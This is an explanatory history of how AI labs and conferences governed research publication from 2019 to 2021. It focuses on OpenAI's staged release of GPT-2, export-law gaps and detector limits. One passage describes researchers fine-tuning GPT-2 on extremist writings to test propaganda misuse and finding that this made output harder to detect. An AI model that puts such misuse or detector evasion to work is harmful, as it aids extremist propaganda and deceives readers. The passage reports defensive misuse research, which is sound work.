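# How AI Researchers and Companies Governed Their Own Publication Decisions, 2019–2021

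## How AI research was shared before 2019, and why no law governed its release

Publication norms in artificial intelligence (AI) are the shared expectations about what researchers publish, when, and in how much detail. Up to the end of 2018, those expectations favoured openness. Researchers put their papers online for anyone to download, often with the software behind them. Between 2019 and 2021, a few companies, conferences and research groups tried to account for the risk that published work might do harm. Some held back models or offered access only through a service they controlled. Others reviewed papers before release or asked authors to write about social consequences. These were attempts at self-regulation, in which researchers, companies or professional bodies set rules and apply them to themselves without legal compulsion.

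Much of the evidence on the period comes from Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with 37 people, held between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane knew of no earlier attempt to reorganise the sharing of AI research around risk. Shevlane admits that the people who answered the emails probably cared more about risk and publication than their colleagues did, so the interviews are better evidence of how the new arrangements worked than of how many researchers wanted them.

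### What a researcher releases

Most of this research concerned neural networks, which are programs made up of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. Training adjusts these numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the network does some task well. A language model, for instance, guesses a missing word in a text, and the training program then changes the weights according to how good the guess was. GPT, a 2018 language model from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, had 117 million parameters, and Google's BERT, from the same year, had 345 million. After a model's general training, other people could train it again for a narrower job, such as sorting texts into categories.

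In a typical project, as Shevlane describes it, researchers start from a familiar kind of model, change something in its design or training, measure the new model on standard tests and write up the scores. They end up with a paper, the code that ran the experiment, a dataset and the model's weights. The experiment also uses computing power ("compute"), which can't be published, so anyone who wants to repeat the training has to own or rent the machines. Shevlane's rough formula is that a trained model equals code plus data plus compute.

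What a reader can do with a release therefore depends on which parts it includes. Someone with only the paper has the idea but must still write the program, collect the data and pay for the training. Someone who also has the code can skip the programming and most of the guesswork, but running it might take many weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more. Data is a serious obstacle when it is private. Google researchers, for example, published work that used an in-house collection of labelled images they did not share. Data is a much smaller obstacle for language models, whose training text came from public web pages that others could also collect.

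A reader who has the weights needs none of this. The weights are the result of training, so anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it or adapt it to a new purpose without paying for the original computation. Open weights, which anyone may download, therefore let people use models they could never have built. Publishing a paper without the weights keeps the model from those people, but a well-funded laboratory can still attempt a replication, an equivalent model built from the published information. When models were small, withholding the weights made little difference, because a reader with the code could soon train the model. As models grew, reproducing them became harder, and withholding the weights became a useful way to limit access.

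Shevlane adds that a model is both information and a tool. It is a file that can be copied perfectly, and the laboratory cannot recall copies from other people's computers. On a suitable machine, it can also classify people, translate or write. Researchers customarily treated models as information, much like the data behind a chart. By 2018, companies already sold services such as image recognition in which the model stayed on the owner's computers. Customers sent it requests, usually through an application programming interface (API), but few researchers thought of that as a way to publish.

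### Papers, preprints and code

The main outlet for AI research was the conference paper. The most prestigious general conferences were NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and others covered specialities such as computer vision. Authors submitted about eight pages, reviewers judged scientific merit, and the conference put the accepted papers on its website. Authors also often posted their papers on arXiv, an online archive of preprints (papers that have not yet passed review), and the conferences generally tolerated this. A paper could therefore be public worldwide before any reviewer had read it, so a conference that later wanted to turn away dangerous work could not keep it from the public by rejecting it.

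Once a paper was published, its authors had no say over how others used its ideas and could expect only a citation. Some companies applied for patents on published techniques, but Shevlane found that the practice was not widespread.

The custom for sharing code was looser. Researchers uploaded it to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software, and linked to it in the paper, which reviewers liked to see. They uploaded finished work so that others could check it and build on it, whereas many open-source programmers develop their software there with help from volunteers. When a model was too expensive for most readers to train themselves, colleagues generally expected the researchers to share its weights as well.

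In practice, researchers were less open than this suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers or laboratories always published systems that a reader could simply run. They often left out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication, more for practical and commercial reasons than ethical ones. Two years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the leading developers as highly but not maximally open in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work and posted preprints, but only sometimes released the code.

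Even so, people defended the norm when they thought it was under attack. When the publisher of *Nature* announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a closed-access journal, there was a backlash from the field, which Whittlestone and Ovadya cite as a sign of how strong the commitment to the norm was. So researchers were already choosing what to release, but not on grounds of risk, which in Shevlane's account had no specific role in the system.

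Researchers and companies followed the custom of open publication out of self-interest at least as much as principle. Employers asked for first-author papers at the major conferences in their job advertisements, and both universities and company laboratories considered publications when deciding on promotion. Bostrom argued that researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because papers showed their skill to peers and future employers, and that this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young people. He wrote that a company that wanted to hire them therefore had a reason to be open "quite independent of any altruistic concern". Companies could also benefit in other ways. A firm that does original research keeps up with the state of the art, and one that gives its software away may earn more from something it sells alongside, such as technical support. Withholding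 research for safety's sake would therefore mean that researchers gave up publications that helped them get jobs and companies gave up a recruiting advantage.

### OpenAI and DeepMind

When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, it introduced itself as a non-profit that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) presented this as an answer to the large companies, which also published papers but whose work ultimately followed commercial interests.

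In private the founders were less committed to openness. On January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Elon Musk, one of the founders and funders, about an essay that criticised open-sourcing AI. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The essay described a scenario in which AI suddenly became much more capable while safe systems were still harder to build than unsafe ones. Sutskever conceded that if OpenAI had published everything by then, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could build an unsafe system. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as powerful AI came nearer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Because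 the emails were private, they are better evidence of motive than the founding statement, and they fit Bostrom's account of why laboratories published.

OpenAI soon had another reason to reconsider because it needed money. OpenAI (2024), in its account of the dispute with Musk, says that the non-profit announced $1 billion in funding commitments but raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Early in 2017 its leaders concluded that their goal would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute. By late that year they and Musk had agreed that the next step was a for-profit company, but not on who should control it, and Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI wrote this while defending itself in court, so its account of who wanted what calls for some caution. But it does establish that OpenAI was seeking a commercial structure before it said anything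 publicly about publishing less.

DeepMind, in London, was the older and much richer laboratory. It was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. It was best known for AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional player at the board game Go in 2016, and it published research papers regularly, according to TechTarget. Business Insider reported that Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, put the staff at about 700 in 2017. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reports a 2018 loss of £470.2 million on revenue of £102.8 million, with staff costs of £398 million and an £883 million loan from its owner. According to DeepMind's filed accounts, the revenue was fees for technical services to other companies in the same group, so DeepMind had no outside customers to lose by publishing. Shevlane has no firm answer for why large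 technology companies paid for such academic laboratories. Possible reasons are prestige, expertise on call and the hope of later products.

On the same day as Sutskever's email, Hassabis also wrote to Musk, saying that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world (copy in Internal Tech Emails). In early 2016, senior people at both laboratories privately expected openness to become dangerous, but the laboratories kept publishing.

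### Two texts of 2018

Bostrom had expressed an academic version of this worry in 2017. He thought more openness would probably do good in the short and medium term, because it would spread useful techniques faster. In the long run, it might make the competition to build very advanced AI so close that no developer could adopt a safety measure that caused delay without falling behind. Because this argument concerned accidents and a future technology, it gave researchers no particular reason to hesitate before publishing a paper in 2018.

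Misuse by people was a more immediate concern. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, and the work grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier. Three of them worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-founded the company Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff in 2021. The report described AI as a dual-use technology, meaning it can be used for good or harm. For example, software that searches programs for security holes can help defenders close them and attackers exploit them.

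On publication the authors asked whether researchers should sometimes abstain from releasing findings, or delay them, for security reasons. They offered four ideas for study:

- an assessment of risk before publication in areas of special concern, such as research on attacks against computer systems, to decide how open a result should be;
- "central access" licensing, in which people use a capability through a provider's service and never receive the system itself;
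- sharing some results only within a chosen circle of people and organisations that meet standards of security and ethics;
- whatever else other dual-use fields had to teach.

Much of what companies and conferences tried over the next three years resembles the proposals in this list. But Brundage and colleagues framed the proposals as questions, and asked whether pre-publication assessment would be premature while few critical systems depended on AI. They also doubted that limiting the spread of code could work by itself, because compliance would be imperfect and a determined, well-funded adversary could steal what it wanted. They thought it more realistic to aim to make things harder for less capable attackers.

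Brundage and colleagues also warned that a company might cite misuse when its real concern was competition, since laboratories that withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. They therefore asked anyone who became less open to say so publicly and give their reasons, so that others could judge them. The request was sensible but difficult to satisfy, because a laboratory that says a model is too dangerous to release can hardly prove it without helping people misuse it. Withholding the model also protects the laboratory's commercial position, whether or not the danger is real.

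The second text was the OpenAI Charter, published later in 2018. It is a short statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument in public at the time.

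The sentence is a forecast, with no test for deciding when a result is too dangerous to publish, no one assigned to apply such a test, and no procedure to follow. It also omits the financial pressure that OpenAI's leaders had been discussing for a year. Readers who knew about that pressure could not tell from the Charter whether it or safety concerns would do more to reduce publishing. OpenAI first acted on the forecast in February 2019, with the language model GPT-2.

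### What other sciences had done

People who wanted new norms for AI looked for precedents, and the nearest was computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software commonly tells the maker first and goes public after the maker has had a chance to repair it. Brundage and colleagues cited this practice as a reason to think that delay could be compatible with science. Security experts had argued over it, and Shevlane recounts that many of them believed only open publication would push companies to repair their products quickly. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Software usually has an identifiable maker who can repair a flaw, after which disclosure does less harm, but no maker can issue a repair for a language model's ability to write convincing false news. Delay then helps only if somebody uses the time to build defences, a condition that Whittlestone and Ovadya attached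 to it.

Biology supplied two more examples. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. According to a brief account by Brundage and colleagues, the meeting promoted a moratorium on certain experiments and started both research into containing modified organisms and a regulatory framework that the research could inform. Leading researchers, notably Paul Berg, played a central part. Asilomar appealed to AI researchers because scientists had seen a danger in their own work and acted on it early. But the meeting dealt with which experiments to do and under what precautions, whereas the AI debate was about whether to publish completed experiments. Regulation also accompanied the biologists' self-restraint.

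The other case concerned publication directly. In 2011 two papers described how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended against publishing them, and the government supported the recommendation. Some scientists replied that other researchers needed the details to know which mutations to watch for in the wild, and that this outweighed the risk of bioterrorism. The dispute reached the World Health Organization. Shevlane observes that both sides at least agreed the virus was dangerous. AI researchers did not agree on what the danger was in their field. Some saw faulty tools that officials trusted too much, others saw systems on their way to exceeding human intelligence, and nobody had settled which results were risky.

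Governments were involved in all of these fields. The biosecurity panel reported to the US government. In 1988, after the first worm to cause much disruption on the early internet, the Defense Department reportedly encouraged researchers at Berkeley not to publish the worm's code, and a defence agency then paid for a centre to coordinate the response to such attacks. In nuclear physics, scientists at first appealed privately for silence, but within a few years the field was under complete military secrecy. Shevlane sees the state's absence from publication decisions as what distinguishes AI from these fields.

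### The law in 2019–2021

That absence is clearest in the American export rules, which one would expect to cover AI software. The Export Administration Regulations let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. But under *§ 734.7 Published*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that dates from 2016 and last changed in 2024, the regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website counts as publication. So does sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to reviewers or conference organisers, provided that the author intends it to be public if they accept it.

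The section has exceptions for certain encryption software and for computer files that can direct a machine to produce a firearm. So the US government could control particular kinds of published software when it wanted to, but it made no such exception for AI. Officials may have been cautious because of the government's experience with cryptography. From the 1970s onwards, it had struggled to restrict the spread of cryptographic research through export controls, and the conflict became one about freedom of speech. Shevlane thought similar controls on AI research could meet a similar backlash.

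Unpublished research came under a neighbouring section. In the edition of the Code of Federal Regulations in force in January 2021, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2021) exempted the results of fundamental research that the researchers intended to publish. If a researcher or company decided to keep the results restricted or proprietary, the exemption lapsed and the results could become subject to the regulations. An export did not necessarily need a licence even then, because the regulations also cover a large class of items that are not on the control list. The regulations could therefore apply to a model's software that a company held back out of caution, but not to the same software once the company had put it on the open internet.

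The same section dealt with review before publication. Research could still count as intended for publication if the review served only to protect patents, or only to prevent accidental disclosure of a sponsor's confidential information, or took place inside a federal agency or federally funded centre. The section did not list a company's own review for harm to society. It also did not require researchers to submit work for government review, but it explained how to treat the results if they did so voluntarily.

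One American rule of the period did single out a kind of AI software. On January 6, 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), imposed a licence requirement on certain programs for analysing images of the earth's surface. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The grounds for this class of control were a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States, or foreign policy. The definition was very narrow. The software had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, for this purpose, and it had to do all of the following:

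1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, so as to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
2. even out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the positive examples;
3. train the network on the examples to detect the object;
4. find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

A program that did everything except provide the graphical interface fell outside the definition. The classification lasted a year unless the Bureau renewed it, and the Bureau extended it to January 6, 2022, according to the law firm Thompson Hine in *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, in *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), saw no direct link between the rule and the Bureau's wider plans for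 controls on "emerging technologies". The rule was part of the export regulations, so the exclusion for published software applied to it as well. As the two texts were worded, a researcher needed no licence to make a program that met the definition freely available online.

Other instruments did not govern the release of AI research either. American policy on dual-use research covered only the life sciences. China's revised export catalogue, issued in August 2020, also controlled the transfer of technology abroad. The AI principles put forward in 2019 by the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were not binding. Such principles could also conflict. The 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI called for AI research to stay open and accessible to all, but also for limits on public dissemination where misuse was very likely and would endanger public health or safety.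 Whittlestone and Ovadya based their paper on the conflict between these two aims.

The European Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021, but it was not yet law by the end of that year. Shevlane reads the proposal as focusing on the provision of AI services rather than on research or the spread of the underlying capabilities. Other Western governments had discussed export controls on AI but had not applied any to research publications.

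Laws on contracts, trade secrets and classified information applied to AI as they did to other fields. But American researchers had no legal duty to assess a paper or model for potential harm before releasing it, and according to Shevlane, neither did researchers in other Western countries. They also had no duty to report a dangerous result to any authority or to withhold one because of the risk. An employer could stop its own staff from publishing, but it could not stop a rival, a university group or a student from putting something equivalent online.

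## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, February to November 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It released the other three over the next nine months. Between releases, it tried to find out how people were using the released versions and how they might use the larger ones.

GPT-2 can continue, one word at a time, any passage that a user types in. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, found through links that users of the discussion site Reddit had shared and other users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the original GPT. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described it as a direct scale-up of GPT, so the method was not new, but the writing was much better. In one sample, a person wrote two sentences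 about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story featuring a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. A user generally needed a few tries to get a good passage. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but the results could be poor on technical subjects. GPT-2 also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

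### How OpenAI reached the decision

The inside account comes mainly from a senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane interviewed and calls Cameron, a pseudonym. According to Cameron, nearly all release decisions at OpenAI began with many people there trying out the new system, as they did with GPT-2 in 2018. They started asking people whether to worry about "deep fakes for text", by analogy with the convincing fake videos that AI could already make. Most people, including Cameron, were unsure, but many became worried once they saw samples. Some told Cameron not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Another interviewee at OpenAI said that misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections was part of the background.

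The concern grew as training continued and the model improved. Around December 2018 or January 2019, Cameron used GPT-2 in an airport to write false news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted the results to colleagues and told them which attempt each one came from, so that they would not suspect a careful selection. They became much more alarmed. Comments that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made at the time support Cameron's account of the testing. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*, Clark says that the testers soon found they could produce "malicious-esque content quite easily". The only evidence for the other motives is what Cameron and a colleague told Shevlane afterwards.

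Cameron said that OpenAI wanted to withhold GPT-2 because of possible misuse, but also as "a symbolic thing", a way to do something other than the default. A member of the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, agreed that there was "some symbolism". Cameron expected AI to progress quickly, and thought that if researchers did not start changing their publication norms while doing so still seemed "like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. By OpenAI's own reasoning, then, the decision could have been right even if GPT-2 was harmless. But people who are warned about a harmless model may discount the next warning.

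OpenAI also worried that Google would publish a similar model first. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related design for language models, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others read it and concluded that Google was close to the same ability and would release its work in the usual way. They wanted to speak first and frame the discussion. Delaying a release achieves little once somebody else has published an equivalent model. OpenAI was also largely guessing. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) admit that before the announcement they did not know whether other laboratories would build and publish similar systems, or how soon.

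### The February announcement and the headlines

On February 14 OpenAI published a paper, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the dataset and the training code, although Shevlane notes that the files on GitHub included some of the code needed for training. The licence let people do almost anything with the small model, but OpenAI added a line asking them to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label its output. Shevlane doubts that this created an enforceable duty and knows of no attempt to enforce it. OpenAI's control therefore depended on withholding the larger files.

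OpenAI feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages (which trick people into handing over passwords or money). It called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model themselves. It hoped to limit how many organisations might do so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

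OpenAI promised to return to the subject in six months but did not announce a schedule of further releases. The term "staged release" appeared in May, and Shevlane observes that the February arrangement at first looked like only a partial release. Solaiman and colleagues, writing later in the year, describe the staged process as something OpenAI chose at the outset, but the February announcement was less definite.

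Many people remember the announcement for the phrase "too dangerous to release", which came from headlines and was not in OpenAI's post. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, so their stories all appeared on February 14. Slashdot's headline that day was *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019). The next day, the Independent dropped the "may be" and attributed the judgement to OpenAI in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). WIRED's headline was *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*.

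OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe but had not known it to be dangerous, and that their concern was with text generators in general. The Next Web blamed the headline writers but also OpenAI, whose email was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems. Blaming both seems fair, since OpenAI had written that it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications", which a headline writer could easily turn into "too dangerous". The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called the result an "overwrought headline". "Too dangerous" was still in use in November, when Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) presented it as OpenAI's own initial verdict.

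### The four steps

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Scientific paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Sample texts from all four versions; part of the training data; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | First version of the report on social impacts; a model agreement for sharing with partners |
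| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; updated report |

Older articles refer to the same two smallest models as 117M and 345M. OpenAI explains on the project's GitHub page, *gpt-2*, that its original parameter counts "were wrong due to an error".

In May, OpenAI defined staged release as the gradual release of a family of models, which gives people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each step. Staging the release by size was the obvious choice because larger versions generally wrote more coherently. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

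For the May release OpenAI listed the factors it had considered:

- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model;
- how much work people still had to do in producing the text;
- how likely other groups were to replicate the model and publish it, and when;
- evidence of how people were using the released version, together with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe;
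- demonstrations of misuse, such as a version that OpenAI had trained to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating;
- the demand for the model for beneficial purposes;
- the opinions of experts and others with a stake in the decision.

OpenAI concluded that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest, and that many others could already train a similar model. Readers could see what went into this judgement, which is more than the OpenAI Charter had offered. But OpenAI said it remained uncertain about some of the factors and attached no weights or thresholds to them, so readers could not tell from the list which finding would have stopped a release.

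OpenAI had evidence for and against further release when it published the 774-million-parameter model in August. In the post announcing the model, it reported that readers found GPT-2's articles almost as convincing as real ones and that detectors were not accurate enough. It said the findings on readers made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. But it had also been in contact with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which weakened the case for withholding the model, although nobody had yet publicly released one of the largest size. OpenAI planned to release its own largest model in a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version changed its mind.

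The method also requires a laboratory to identify an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available, which Shevlane calls the identification problem. GPT-2 suited the method unusually well because machine-generated writing of this quality was only just becoming possible. But the need for novelty also narrowed the discussion. Language models could help a government monitor what people write, for instance, but existing models such as BERT were already about as good at the relevant tasks. Withholding GPT-2 would have made no clear difference to such monitoring, so OpenAI's post concentrated on generated text.

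The laboratory also has to keep the larger models secret until it releases them. OpenAI did this in 2019. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

### The research partnerships

Public use of the small models could reveal only so much about the large ones, so OpenAI also gave some outside researchers early access. By August it had four partners:

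- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by language models.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", inputs that bring out a model's tendencies on subjects such as race and gender.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's output after someone had trained the model further on specialised text.

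Partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, used it through a secure interface, or both. Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement. The agreement let a partner use the model without charge for internal research on language processing, within a list of uses approved for that partner. The partner could not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a final report. Thirty days before submitting a manuscript to a publisher, it had to send the manuscript to OpenAI for a safety review. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement significantly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

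These terms gave OpenAI a great deal of power over the partners who were supposed to inform its decision, because it chose them and could stop them from publishing. It could do so only on safety grounds, which gave the partners real protection, but the summary names no outside arbiter for disputes over what counts as a safety ground. The partners also worked closely with OpenAI. Cornell and Middlebury researchers co-wrote its report, and one of OpenAI's policy researchers later wrote on the same subject with two of them (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2021, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors would have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering results.

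The arrangement was also slow because each agreement took extensive negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, much as geneticists share data. They recognised that every additional partner makes a leak or hack more likely. Only the work from Cornell and Middlebury has its own appendix of results in the November report.

### Whether readers believed GPT-2

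Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested whether readers found news articles written by GPT-2 credible. In their early experiments, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest, and a person then selected the better results, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. Solaiman and colleagues give somewhat different figures for selected samples, about 66% for the 355-million-parameter version and around 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the figure for real articles. In one round, the selector kept the 3 or 4 most readable texts out of 20. Because a person chose the samples, these figures overstate how credible GPT-2's writing was without human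 help.

In October, Kreps and McCain ran a study without the selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story apiece and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

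The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. If the rescaling was linear, that is about 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0 out of 4 on each question. The 355-million version scored significantly lower than the other two, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other, though Kreps and McCain presumed they would with more respondents. The largest model received full marks on all three questions from 19 of its 200 readers, compared with 14 for the 774-million version.

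In the comments, one reader objected that a story made no sense because it mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others noticed errors but explained them away. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written the text. Kreps and McCain later made the same point in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*.

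The test was narrow because all the stories came from one sentence on one subject, this round had no human-written story for comparison, and the respondents were better educated and more Democratic than Americans in general. It also measured whether respondents believed a story, not how the story affected them. Kreps and McCain say in the Brookings article that misinformation does not necessarily change most readers' minds, although it can harden the views they already hold.

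OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. That inference is reasonable, but only because the 774-million-parameter model was already public. The study found a bigger jump between the 355-million and 774-million models, and OpenAI had released the 774-million model in August, before Kreps and McCain ran the study. When a laboratory compares each model with the last one it released, several modest increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking serious.

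OpenAI's own tests for bias gave similar results. Its staff gave the two largest models prompts such as "The criminal was" and sorted at least 100 continuations of each. Both models tended to describe the criminal as a man. Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models on gender, race or religion, but they did find one in how the models handled languages that do not use the Latin alphabet.

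### Extremist text

The Middlebury researchers asked whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to write its propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. The white supremacist collection consisted of manifestos by right-wing terrorists, and the jihadist collection consisted of translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They then had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, producing about 50 texts per copy.

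To judge the results, they looked for the words most distinctive of each copy's output and used a program to sort the texts by topic. The texts fell into clear ideological groups and picked up the vocabulary of their sources. There were lapses, such as a text from the white-supremacist copy that called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because the source included a long passage setting out arguments against Christianity to refute them.

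They also ran a small sample of texts through the public detector for Grover, a fake-news model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Fine-tuning made the texts much harder to detect. But the detector almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so the researchers argued that there would be grounds for suspicion if even one or two per cent of the texts from a single account or network were flagged.

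OpenAI summarised the Middlebury researchers' work as showing that extremist groups can misuse GPT-2. The work showed that people with some technical skill could adapt the model, but not that any group wanted to do so or that the propaganda would recruit anyone. The researchers had not yet tested their texts on readers but planned to do so next.

### Why 95% detection was not enough

If websites could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, its release would matter less. OpenAI built several detectors in 2019. A simple one from May, which counted words and pairs of words, correctly classified 88% of texts as human or machine-written when the machine text came from the smallest model, but only 74% when it came from the largest. Guessing would have scored 50%. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% respectively when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, which makes the writing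 more predictable.

The November detector was based on a language model called RoBERTa. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on 5,000 passages from the web and 5,000 from GPT-2, none of which it had seen in training. It was right about 95% of the time when the GPT-2 passages came from the largest model. It did worse on short texts, and needed about 70 English words to exceed 90% accuracy. Accuracy also depended on how GPT-2 chose its words, a setting users can change. A detector trained on text from small models did poorly on text from large ones. In a separate test of an earlier method, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy to 76%.

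Even 95% is much less useful than it sounds, because half the passages in the test came from GPT-2, whereas on most websites the share would be far smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that a website receives a million posts and 1% of them are synthetic. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of the synthetic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones:

- 10,000 posts are synthetic, and the detector flags 9,500 of them;
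- 990,000 posts are human, and the detector flags 49,500 of them.

Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged posts are synthetic, so a website that deleted them all would remove about five human posts for every synthetic one. If the detector were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones, and about 91% of its flags would be correct. This is why OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

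OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how many accounts share an IP address or how fast someone posts. Large websites already used such signals against spam written by people. OpenAI still released the new detector to help researchers, but admitted that it would also help people practise evading it.

### The full release and the evidence on misuse

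OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model on November 5, 2019. It explained that the model's output was only slightly more credible than the previous model's, and that publishing the weights would help others detect GPT-2's output. It had also seen useful applications of the smaller versions, including tools that complete code, correct grammar and help people write. It also wanted to complete the staged release so that later developers would have a full test case to learn from.

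Other researchers had meanwhile published models of similar or greater size. OpenAI acknowledged the larger ones but said it had simply continued with its plan. Cameron, however, admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed a malicious person's access to a model of this quality by about 4 to 7 months.

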